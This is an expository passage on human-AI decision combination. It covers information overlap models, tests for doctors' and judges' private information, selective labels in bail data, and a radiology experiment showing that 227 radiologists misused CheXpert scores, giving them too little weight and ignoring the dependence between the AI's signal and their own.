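Most pairs of signals are somewhere between full independence and full redundancy. Amin and colleagues measure where with a model in which the person and the AI estimate a quantity, such as the severity of an illness. The world contains many equally informative cues about this quantity, and each cue has its own independent error. The person averages the cues they have, and the AI averages its own. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

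λ = number of cues that both have / number of cues the AI has

The model describes how sharp an estimate is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let τ_H be the precision of the person's signal and τ_A that of the AI's. The part of the AI's signal that is new to the person has precision

τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

Amin and colleagues call this the incremental precision. If the loss is the squared error, the AI's marginal value is the amount by which the new information reduces the remaining variance:

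marginal value of the AI = 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) − 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_new)

τ_0 is the precision of the prior, which is what everyone knows before seeing any cues. Suppose τ_0 is 1 and both signals have a precision of 2. With no overlap, the incremental precision is 2 and the AI's marginal value is 1/3 − 1/5 = 0.133. With an overlap of one half, the incremental precision is 0.25/0.375, or about 0.67, and the marginal value falls to 0.061. Because the two signals are equally precise, 0.061 is also the marginal value of adding the person's signal to the AI's.

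An overlap of one half removes more than half of the AI's value. Half of the AI's cues are still new, and on their own they would have a precision of 1, not 0.67. But the AI gives a single number that mixes new and old cues, and the person in the model can compare it only with an overall impression. The AI would be worth 0.083 to someone who remembered every cue and knew which ones the AI had also used, because they could subtract the shared cues.

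An AI also adds less for people who are already good at the task. When the person's signal and the AI's don't overlap, raising the precision of the person's signal from 2 to 4 cuts the AI's marginal value from 0.133 to 0.057. All these values assume that the person combines the signals correctly. Someone who ignores the overlap can do worse with the AI than without it.

### Does overlap change as AI improves?

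Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field and stays roughly the same from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose an AI can access 600 of 1,000 cues, and a person has 300 cues, 240 of which are among those 600. A weak AI that picks up 100 of the accessible cues at random will share about 40 of them with the person. A stronger AI that picks up 500 at random will share about 200, so in both cases the person also has about 40% of the AI's cues.

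Even so, the person has less to add as the AI improves. The weak AI lacks 260 of the person's 300 cues, and the stronger one lacks 100. An AI that used everything it could access would lack only the 60 cues that are the person's contextual information.

Stable overlap is also compatible with Nalisnick and colleagues' finding that conditional independence becomes less realistic as AI improves. In this example, the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's rises from 0.23 with the weak AI to 0.52 with the stronger one. The AI's errors come increasingly from the same cues as the person's, even though the proportion of the AI's cues that the person shares hasn't changed.

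The argument for stability assumes that the AI picks up accessible cues at random. If it learned the features that are obvious to experts first, the overlap would start high and fall as the AI improved. The argument also assumes that the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of data, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of data or changes in what people pay attention to would alter the overlap. If a hospital gave the AI patient records containing 50 of the person's 60 contextual cues, the AI could access 650 cues, of which the person has 290, so the overlap would rise to about 45%. More importantly, the person would have only 10 cues left that the AI can't access. If the hospital instead gave the AI a new sensor with 150 cues that the person never sees, the overlap would fall to 32%. The stability claim is therefore more plausible for successive versions of an AI that reads only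 X-rays than for an AI that starts to receive clinical notes or laboratory results as well.

### Testing for private information

Researchers can't count cues in a real hospital, so they have to infer private information from decisions and outcomes. Comparing the person's accuracy with the algorithm's isn't enough, because a less accurate person can still have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

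Alur and colleagues show this with a formula, which we can illustrate with hospital stays. The average stay is 10 days. A recorded condition makes it three days longer or shorter, and a fact that only the doctor knows makes it one day longer or shorter. The algorithm correctly uses the recorded condition, so it predicts 7 or 13 days and is always wrong by one day. The doctor notices both facts but adds or subtracts only one day for each, and so is always wrong by two days. Yet the two predictions together give the exact answer. When the algorithm predicts 7 days, the stay will be 6 days if the doctor predicts 8, and 8 days if the doctor predicts 10.

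Alur and colleagues therefore test whether the person's decisions still help to predict the outcome once the algorithm's inputs are known. They find pairs of patients with identical inputs and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the doctor's two decisions. They repeat the coin tosses many times and count how often the reshuffled decisions have as few errors as the real ones. If the doctor knows nothing useful beyond the inputs, swapping should make no difference on average. If the real decisions are better than almost all the reshuffled ones, this is evidence that the doctor used information the algorithm didn't have.

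The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to hospitalize. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine patient characteristics to rate the risk from 0 to 23. It doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can worsen bleeding, but a doctor can ask. Hospitalization counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

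| Decision rule | Patients hospitalized | Accuracy | Patients with a bad outcome who were hospitalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Hospitalize if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Hospitalize if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Hospitalize if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The simple rules were more accurate than the doctors, and two of them missed almost as few serious cases as the doctors did. But the test found strong evidence that the doctors had additional information. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the decisions would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in only two. In the other 956, swapping made no difference because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Without additional information, the 44 pairs where swapping changed the number of errors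 should have split about evenly. The result doesn't depend on how the two kinds of error are weighted, since every harmful swap creates one false positive and one false negative.

The test shows that private information exists, but the amount may be small. The doctors made about 40 fewer errors among these 2,000 patients than a coin toss within each pair would have, a gain of two percentage points in accuracy. They hospitalized nearly everyone, so they had few chances to show that they could tell similar patients apart.

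What the result means depends on how researchers match the patients. If matched patients are identical in every input, no algorithm trained on those inputs could reproduce what the doctor adds, so the doctor must have other information. If researchers match patients only on the AI score, the doctor may pass the test just by reading the shared data better. Exact matching is impossible with X-rays because no two images are the same, and Alur and colleagues say their method doesn't work well for such complex data.

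The test also doesn't account for the possibility that decisions change outcomes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studies this problem in college advising, where advisors choose which students to help. Suppose students with identical records do better after an advisor steps in. The advisor may have known which students would benefit, or the help may have worked equally well for everyone. Finding a connection doesn't show that the advisor's action improved a student's chances. The study therefore recommends looking for other evidence that advisors use information the algorithm lacks, such as descriptions of how they make decisions.

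### Measuring how much it adds

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how much useful information a person adds by fitting two models to past cases. One predicts the truth from the AI's predictions alone, and the other from the AI's predictions and the person's decisions. They then find the best decision under each model and compare the average results. The difference is an estimate of how much the person's decisions add to the AI's predictions. The researchers have to evaluate the models on cases they didn't use for fitting, because a model with more inputs can otherwise look better just by fitting noise.

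This method detects private information only if it affects the recorded decisions. For example, if a doctor knows that a patient takes blood thinners but would have hospitalized the patient anyway, the data won't reflect that knowledge. The true value of the doctor's private information can therefore be higher than the estimate, especially if the record contains only yes-or-no decisions.

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests as the ground truth. Each of five image-reading AI models added information to the radiologists' written reports, and the reports added information to every model. The blood tests strengthen this result somewhat because they don't depend on another radiologist's opinion. But the comparison doesn't show whether the reports added information because the radiologists had contextual information or because they read the X-rays better.

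In an experiment with house prices, Guo and colleagues tested whether an AI with more complementary information also helps people more. They asked 421 people to estimate prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But one also used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret, by changing the scales and calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". According to the measure, this AI could reduce the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own estimates, compared with 2.0 for the other AI. In practice, people's errors fell only slightly more with it, by 6.2 points compared with 6.0. The gap widened to 1.6 points when people also saw an explanation highlighting where the AI had information that they lacked.

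Guo and colleagues also analyzed data on deepfakes, which are videos faked with AI. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions first, their judgements still contained only about 30%. They had access to most of the useful information but didn't make full use of it. A high marginal value therefore shows how much information could help if people used it correctly, and they may gain far less from it in practice.

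### When the outcome is missing

All these methods require the outcome of each case, but in many fields the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced it when they studied which emergency patients doctors test for a heart attack, because untested patients have no test result.

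A judge's private information makes it harder to estimate risk from court data, which record outcomes only for released defendants. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 who seem reliable in court, and six of them miss their court date. If the judge's impression is just noise, about 10% of the 40 jailed defendants would also have missed it. If the impression is informative, perhaps half of them would have. The court's data are the same in either case, and the share of the whole group that would have missed court could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would estimate 10% for everyone with this record. It might then recommend releasing all 100, even if the judge had good reasons to jail the 40.

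In their bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to compare an algorithm's decisions with those of judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behavior after release was known. The algorithm then chose additional defendants from this group to jail, until it jailed as many as a stricter judge would, and the researchers compared the resulting crime rates. This works if lenient and strict judges receive similar cases, which is plausible when courts assign cases almost at random.

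Another approach is to assume that, among people with identical records, the judge's decision is unrelated to what those people would do if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate the performance of algorithms exactly under this kind of assumption, as long as some people with every type of record are released. But the assumption implies that the judge has no useful private information, so it can't help measure that information, and if it is false, the algorithm's estimated performance may be wrong. Without the assumption, the paper obtains only a range of possible answers, and only for a specific choice of losses.

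Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that without further assumptions, no pattern of decisions can show that a judge predicts badly, because private information or preferences could always make the decisions correct. To test judges, Rambachan adds two assumptions. The first is that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, can affect a judge's estimate of the risk but not how the judge weighs the two errors. The second is that the researcher can use the near-random assignment of cases to judges to bound how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court.

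The test checks whether a judge released defendants who were riskier on average than others the judge jailed. A judge who predicts risk correctly and uses one threshold releases people below it and jails people above it. Any group of released defendants should therefore have a lower average risk than any group of jailed defendants, whatever private information the judge has. Suppose 45% of the released defendants with a bad record miss court, while at most 30% of the jailed defendants with a good record would have done so. If the judge weighs errors the same way for both groups, no private information can justify these decisions.

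By this test, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. Their beliefs about risk differed too little between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The true share may be higher, because judges whose decisions pass the test may also make mistakes. Rambachan's method also allows preferences and private information to differ between judges, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with all judges together and had to assume that judges did not differ in either.

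Rambachan then estimated what would happen if an algorithm took over some or all of the decisions of the judges who made these mistakes. The outcome measure was a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing rates. Replacing only the judges' mistaken decisions about the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk never made the result worse, and it improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Replacing these judges completely could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse, depending on the weights, so a judge who makes clear mistakes with some defendants can still be worth keeping for others.

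An experiment can avoid the selective-labels problem by using cases for which researchers have an assessment of the truth regardless of what participants decide. Agarwal and colleagues used the diagnostic standard as that assessment. They measured the benefit of clinical history by showing it to radiologists for some cases and withholding it for others.

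## An experiment with 227 radiologists

To find out how well radiologists use an AI score, researchers need to know what radiologists conclude with and without it, on cases where there is also some assessment of the truth. Hospital records rarely contain all of this, so Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients under controlled conditions. They first released the results in 2023 and last revised them in August 2026.

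Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals, so diagnosing X-rays through a website was close to their normal job. Another 33 were staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% of participants had used AI tools for radiology before.

### What the radiologists saw

The cases came from 324 patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI scores and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. This gave four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI scores, with the history, and with both.

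The clinical history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the note from the doctor who ordered the X-ray. Some notes are much more useful than others. One contains only the word "Trauma", while in another the doctor describes a 74-year-old woman who had a fall that nobody saw, and asks the radiologist to check for broken ribs, pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

The AI scores came from CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The training data included none of the images from the experiment's 324 patients. CheXpert uses only the image, so the patients' histories were contextual information that it did not have.

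For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present. They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up, unless they had ruled the finding out. The main analysis covers two broad findings for which CheXpert gives a score. One is airspace opacity, the kind of pale patch described earlier, and the other is cardiomediastinal abnormality, where the heart or the middle of the chest looks abnormal.

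Before starting, the radiologists read instructions, watched a video and saw how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests. They also looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's scores, which gave them some chance to learn when to trust it. They then had to answer true-or-false questions correctly, including one on whether the AI used the clinical history. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. If they used the scores badly, it probably wasn't because they misunderstood what the scores were or distrusted the AI.

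Some of the teleradiologists, chosen at random, could also win a $120 bonus. Their chance of winning fell as the mean squared error of their probabilities rose, so their best strategy was to report the probabilities they believed. If a radiologist believes that the probability of a finding is 40%, reporting 40% gives an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.40 for reporting 0%. The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results.

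### Three designs

Agarwal and colleagues needed two kinds of comparison. To estimate the average effect of the AI scores, they had to compare many readings with and without them. To study how a radiologist updates, they needed the same radiologist's report on the same patient both with and without the score. But a radiologist who sees a patient twice may remember the first reading. No single experiment deals with all of this, so they ran three:

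| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 159 | 33 | 35 |
| Patients per radiologist | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Readings per radiologist | 60 | 240 | 100 |
| Same patient with and without AI scores | Never | Yes, at least two weeks apart | Yes, always without the scores first |

In design 1, each radiologist read 15 patient cases in each of the four conditions, in random order, and never saw a patient twice. Memory of a patient therefore can't affect the results, but we can't compare the same radiologist's reports on the same patient across conditions.

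The VinMec radiologists took part in design 2. They read every patient's case in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap was meant to let them forget the cases.

In Design 3, the radiologists read all 50 patients' cases without AI scores and then read them again with the scores, so the design doesn't depend on their forgetting scores they saw earlier. The drawback is that they might do better the second time simply because they had already read the cases once.

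All three designs compare each radiologist with themselves. Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing separate groups would have required far more of them, and their time is expensive.

### The diagnostic standard

The researchers also needed to know which patients had each finding. For most findings in the chest, no definitive test exists. An enlarged heart, for example, can be confirmed only by imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where better tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients who already look ill, so the selective-labels problem arises again.

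Agarwal and colleagues used a diagnostic standard instead. Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York, each with at least ten years of experience, saw the X-ray and history of all 324 patients and estimated the probabilities of findings. A finding counts as present if their average probability is above 50%. Averaging keeps information that a majority vote would lose. If two experts say 90% and three say 45%, the average is 63% and the finding counts as present, although a majority considers it absent. By this standard, about 15% of the patient-finding pairs in the main analysis are positive.

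"Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the five experts. The main measure is the deviation, or distance, of the reported probability from the standard, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A radiologist who reports 30% has a deviation of 0.3 if the case is negative and 0.7 if it is positive.

The radiologists' recommendations to treat or follow up agreed with the standard in 73% of cases. That number means little by itself, because never recommending treatment or follow-up would have agreed in about 85% of cases, and a careful radiologist may well want a follow-up for a finding that is probably absent.

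### What an ideal combination could achieve

The AI's AUROC for the two main findings was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have ranked patients more accurately by using the AI's predictions instead of their own.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the Bayesian benchmark with the logistic regression described earlier, which predicts the diagnostic standard from the AI score and a radiologist's own probability. The radiologists gave that probability after seeing the patient's history but not the AI score, so it reflected everything they normally know. The combined prediction had an AUROC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. The combined prediction ranks a random positive case below a random negative one 12% of the time, compared with 15% for the AI alone.

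The regression uses one set of weights for everyone, so a report of 40% counts the same whether it comes from an excellent radiologist or a weak one. This is why 14% of the radiologists did better alone than this "optimal" combination, even though Blackwell's result implies that a correct combination is never worse than either party. A combination fitted only to the best radiologists would give their reports more weight and should do at least as well as they do alone. So 0.88 is a benchmark for a typical radiologist's report, and the best radiologists could exceed it.

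The AI's rank also depends on the finding. It beat 89% of the radiologists at detecting atelectasis (partial lung collapse), but only 43% at detecting pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Adding the radiologist's report to the AI score didn't raise the rank for pneumothorax.

Each radiologist read few positive cases, so the individual AUROCs are noisy, and three came out below 0.5, worse than guessing. The researchers reduced the noise by pulling every estimate part of the way towards the average. Large differences between radiologists remained, so an average comparison with the AI does not apply to all of them. The AI was better than most of these radiologists, but more than a fifth did at least as well as the AI.

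### What changed on average

The radiologists did have something to add. Among patients with similar AI scores, their unaided probabilities were higher for those who had the finding than for those who didn't. With an AI that beats most of them and useful information of their own, they should have improved when they saw the scores. Here are the average effects of adding the AI scores or the history to the X-ray:

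| | X-ray alone | Effect of AI scores | Effect of clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI score | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Deviation from the diagnostic standard | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Seconds per patient (designs 1 and 2) | 154 | +6 | +8 |

The radiologists clearly used the AI's scores, since seeing them cut the average distance between their reports and the AI's by 18.3%. But the reports got no closer to the diagnostic standard. The estimated effect is a tiny worsening with a standard error of 0.004, which makes an average improvement of more than about 2% unlikely. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI.

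Clinical history reduced the deviation from the standard by 4.0%, a modest but statistically significant improvement. Showing the history and the scores together had no effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

The choice of these two findings deserves some scrutiny, because researchers with many findings to choose from can select those that favor a particular result. Agarwal (2022, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*) registered design 2 in January 2022, with main outcomes that pooled either all findings or all those with an AI score. Agarwal added the group of top-level findings in June, in the registration for designs 1 and 3, after design 2 had ended. But the choice doesn't seem to drive the result for AI. Across the larger set of findings with a score, seeing the scores changed the average deviation by only 0.001, again in the wrong direction.

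The results look slightly better by a different measure. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyzed the data for all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, counting a report as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI scores and 90.61% with them. That is about one fewer error in every 200 judgements, still far less than the improvement the benchmark suggests is possible.

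### Where the scores helped and where they hurt

The scores' average effect on accuracy was close to zero, but they helped with some cases and hurt with others. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by AI score into five equal ranges. When the score was below 0.2, meaning the AI was fairly confident that the finding was absent, seeing it brought the radiologists closer to the standard. When the score was in the uncertain middle, seeing it made their probabilities less accurate and their decisions more often wrong. Scores between 0.6 and 0.8 seemed to help, but there were too few such cases to be sure.

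The researchers also sorted the cases in designs 2 and 3 by what the radiologist had reported without the AI. The scores helped when the radiologist had been unsure and hurt when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent.

This second pattern is weaker evidence, because chance alone can produce a similar one. Suppose a radiologist's reports on the same healthy patient vary from day to day between 5% and 35%, with an average of 20%. If the first report is 5%, the next will probably be higher and so less accurate, and if the first is 35%, the next will probably be lower and so more accurate. Anyone who sorts cases by the first report will then find that confident radiologists got worse and unsure ones improved, even if the AI had no effect.

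Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show how large this effect can be in data from 140 of the same radiologists. When they measured a radiologist's unaided error and the gain from AI on the same cases, less accurate radiologists seemed to gain much more. When they measured the two on separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Sorting by AI score avoids this problem because a patient's score is the same on every reading, so the finding that uncertain scores do harm is more reliable than the finding that less accurate radiologists gain more.

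Yu and colleagues also sorted the cases by how far the score was from the experts' average probability. Scores that were off by less than 20 percentage points reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. Scores that were off by more than 80 points increased it by 16.8 points, but such scores were very rare. The radiologists evidently couldn't tell reliably when the AI was wrong. Scores that were too low did less harm than scores that were too high by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring from this how radiologists think, because the AI's error is related to many other features of a case.

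### Could a correct decision-maker look like this?

Blackwell's guarantee holds at every score, whether 0.1 or 0.5, so harm in the uncertain range can't be a necessary tradeoff for gains elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were not correctly combining the algorithm's predictions with their own information.

The argument needs one more step because deviation from the standard differs from decision loss. If a radiologist puts 100 patients at 10% when the correct probability given their AI scores is 40%, staying at 10% gives an average deviation of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Moving to 40% raises it to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, even though the probability is now right. The mean squared error does improve, from 0.33 to 0.24. Counting wrong decisions isn't conclusive either, because a radiologist may rightly accept more false alarms to avoid missed cases.

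The evidence that the radiologists made a mistake comes from comparing them directly with the Bayesian benchmark, since a rise in deviation at uncertain scores doesn't prove one by itself. Agarwal and colleagues used the boosted trees described earlier to estimate what a correct decision-maker would have reported for the same patients. That decision-maker's deviation falls with the AI scores, including in the uncertain range. When the score was between 0.2 and 0.6, the radiologists also raised their probabilities on average, whereas the correct decision-maker would have lowered them.

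Part of that gap could arise because radiologists generally reported probabilities that were too high. Across all conditions, the average report was 23%, while only about 15% of cases were positive. But uncertain scores still did harm after the researchers recalibrated the reports to match actual frequencies. They attribute the failure mainly to radiologists giving the AI score too little weight and treating it as independent of what they already knew.

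### How much depends on the five experts

Five experts can share a mistake, so closeness to their average isn't the same as being right. Agarwal and colleagues reply that patients would probably benefit from diagnoses closer to the pooled opinion of several specialists, and that the US Food and Drug Administration often accepts similar standards when it evaluates medical AI. They also repeated the analysis with other standards. Two of these replace the Mount Sinai experts with the pooled reports of the other participants in the experiment, about 16 per case. In this table, a negative effect means that reports moved closer to the standard:

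| Standard | Share of radiologists the AI beats | Effect of AI scores | Effect of clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts, threshold of 50% | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Five experts, threshold of 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Five experts, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Five experts, average probability without a threshold | not applicable | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Other participants who saw the history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
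| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

The standard errors are 0.003 or 0.004. The central result holds up well, since the AI scores give at most a slight benefit under any standard and do clear harm under one. The AI's lead over the radiologists is less secure. When the standard is the participants' own pooled judgement, the AI beats fewer than half of them. Perhaps the participants share habits that the Mount Sinai experts don't have, in which case this standard overstates their accuracy. The original standard may also overstate the AI's accuracy. There is no way to tell without a true diagnosis.

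Seeing the clinical history may make a radiologist agree more with the five experts simply because they saw it too. For instance, a note that mentions a suspected pneumonia may lead every reader towards that diagnosis, whether or not the patient has it. The benefit of clinical history grows when the standard comes from participants who saw the history and disappears when it comes from participants who didn't. Symptoms and laboratory results plausibly still help with a diagnosis, but the 4.0% benefit could reflect better diagnosis, the history's influence on both radiologists and experts, or a mix of the two.

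### An older AI and past patients

CheXpert dates from 2019, and later systems differ from it in more than accuracy. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a system whose first stage of fine-tuning alone used 384,208 images. Other systems explain their findings. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists received either a bare list of findings or the AI's full reasoning with a draft report. They noted that with only the list, they still had to return to the image to locate and describe the finding. With the full reasoning, they were more inclined to look again if the AI disagreed with them.

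The figures of 78% and 0.88 therefore describe one AI and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The radiologists' mistakes may persist as AI improves, because they are mistakes in using a probability, and a radiologist can't tell from a more accurate probability how much of the information behind it they already have. But that argument applies only to AI that gives probabilities. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyzes the radiologists' data, contrasts the precise scores in that data with the qualitative recommendations in its own experiment. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other kinds of assistance, such as generative AI.

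The radiologists also knew that these were past patients whom their answers couldn't affect. They might therefore have been less careful than at work, but they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients at Stanford. Agarwal and colleagues found that both groups disagreed with the diagnostic standard in about 19% of cases. This comparison is approximate because software had to turn the original written reports into yes-or-no answers.

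It also covers only readings without AI. In a hospital, a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI may be held responsible, which could change how much weight radiologists give its score. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in live use. Radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones. These rates don't show how much the AI influenced the radiologists, who might have reached most of the same conclusions alone.

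### Did they remember the patients?

In design 2, a radiologist might remember an AI score from an earlier session when reading the same case without AI, which would make the AI seem less useful than it is. Some researchers accept this risk. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice with no fixed gap between the readings, and the researchers relied on shuffling the order.

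Agarwal and colleagues tested directly whether radiologists remembered the scores. If they did, those who had seen a patient's score in the first session should have reported probabilities closer to it in the second. Their reports were no closer, but scores shown during the second session did move them. The average effect of the AI scores was also close to zero in design 1, where no patient appeared twice. The radiologists in design 2 did not get noticeably better at using the scores over the four sessions.

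## Errors people make in combining

The radiologists' reports moved towards the AI's scores but got no closer to the diagnostic standard. The radiologists could have adjusted too little, too much or in the wrong direction, and each mistake would need a different remedy. To tell these mistakes apart, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation that measures how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI's evidence and to their own.

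### Two weights

The economist David Grether introduced the equation in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule. It is the correct rule with a weight in front of each term:

reported log-odds = *b* × log-likelihood ratio of the AI score + *d* × log-odds given the private signal

Someone who combines correctly has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The weights multiply logarithms, so they act as exponents on the odds. With *b* = 0.5, for example, a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of its square root, 2.

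Automation neglect means that *b*, the weight on the AI's evidence, is smaller than *d*, the weight on the person's own evidence, so the person gives the AI too little weight relative to themselves. Automation bias means that *b* is larger than *d*. If both weights are 0.5, the person balances the two sources correctly but reports probabilities too close to 50%.

The equation does not specify which likelihood ratio the person uses. The correct one compares patients with the same private signal. A person with signal-dependence neglect instead uses the ratio for patients in general, as if the AI score and their own signal were conditionally independent. They can make this mistake even if both weights are 1. Correlation neglect, which economists have studied in laboratory experiments, is the special case where the signals follow normal distributions. If the correlation is positive, ignoring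 it makes people react too strongly. With other distributions, ignoring the dependence can also make them update in the wrong direction.

### Why underweighting the AI does no harm

Suppose a radiologist uses the correct likelihood ratio and weights their own signal correctly but underweights the AI, so that *d* is 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1. The reported log-odds then move in the right direction, but not far enough. If this smaller move crosses the treatment threshold, the full move would have crossed it too. So whenever the AI score changes the radiologist's decision, the new decision is better.

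Take a radiologist who puts the probability of pneumonia at 25% and treats when it exceeds one third. The AI score has a correct likelihood ratio of 3, which should raise the probability to 50%. If the radiologist gives the log of that ratio a weight of *b* = 0.5, they reach 37% and rightly treat. With *b* = 0.26, they reach only 31% and don't treat, so they waste the AI's evidence and make the same decision they would have made without it.

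Overweighting gives no such protection. If the correct likelihood ratio is 1.3, the probability should rise from 25% to 30%, and the patient should go untreated. A radiologist with *b* = 2 raises it to 36% and treats the patient. Overweighting does harm when the evidence is moderately strong, as it is here, because with very strong evidence the radiologist would make the same decision without overreacting.

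Agarwal and colleagues prove both results. They also prove that a *d* other than 1 can do harm unless the threshold is 50%. With *d* = 0.88 and an AI score that carries no evidence, a radiologist's estimate moves from 32% to 34%, just enough to cross a threshold of one third. The guarantee for automation neglect therefore depends on the radiologist weighing their own signal correctly (*d* = 1).

### Counting the same evidence twice

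Signal-dependence neglect can do harm whatever the weights are, as long as both are above zero. Suppose the base rate of pneumonia is 20% and the threshold for treatment is one third. A radiologist who has read the X-ray and the patient's history estimates 25%, and the AI score is 30%.

Both numbers are above the base rate, so each looks like evidence for pneumonia. The odds from the AI score are 3/7, and dividing them by the base-rate odds of 1/4 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.71. A radiologist who assumes the score is independent multiplies their own odds of 1/3 by 1.71, gets odds of 0.57, or a probability of 36%, and treats the patient.

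The faint opacity that raised the radiologist's estimate may also account for much of the rise in the AI score. The radiologist should ask how high the score usually is for an image like this one. Suppose that 400 patients have the same private signal, and 100 of them have pneumonia. The AI gives a score of 30% to 14 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and to 60 of the 300 without it. Most of the patients with pneumonia have higher scores, so 30% is lower than one would expect for a patient with pneumonia. The correct likelihood ratio for this score is 14% over 20%, or 0.7, and the correct probability of pneumonia is 14 out of 74, or 19%.

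The AI score should have lowered the radiologist's estimate, although the score itself was higher than that estimate. Here are the results of several ways to combine the two:

| How the radiologist combines | Likelihood ratio used | Probability | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | none | 25% | No |
| Combines correctly | 0.7 | 19% | No |
| Only underweights the AI (*b* = 0.26, *d* = 1) | 0.7 | 23% | No |
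| Only ignores the dependence (*b* = 1, *d* = 1) | 1.71 | 36% | Yes |
| Uses the weights fitted to the radiologists (*b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88) | 1.71 | 30% | No |

With a threshold of one third, a needless treatment is half as bad as a missed pneumonia. If each missed pneumonia counts as a loss of 1, treating all 74 patients gives a loss of 30 from 60 needless treatments, while treating none gives a loss of 14 from 14 missed cases. Ignoring the dependence therefore more than doubles the loss compared with not having the AI.

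The last row combines both mistakes. The radiologist still moves in the wrong direction, from 25% to 30%, but underweighting the AI keeps the move small, so the decision stays correct. About half of the move comes from the weight of 0.88 on the radiologist's own signal, which would by itself raise 25% to 28%, rather than from the AI's evidence.

The two errors can partly offset each other. If a training course persuaded this radiologist to trust the AI more but didn't teach them about the overlap, they would start treating patients like this one.

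### What the radiologists' reports show

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 come from 11,420 pairs of reports by the 68 radiologists in designs 2 and 3, who judged the same patients with and without AI scores. In each pair, the report without the score gives the radiologist's own log-odds, and the equation is fitted to the report with the score.

A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may give two different answers, and this noise would distort the estimated weights. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use other radiologists' reports on the same case as instruments, so they rely only on the part of a report that those other reports can predict. This correction changes the size of the weights but not the main conclusions.

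The three versions of the equation being compared differ in how much of the dependence the radiologists take into account. In a correct version, the remaining errors should be unrelated to the AI's score and to the other radiologists' reports. The J-statistic measures how far the errors depart from this condition, so a lower value is better.

| What the radiologist takes into account | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
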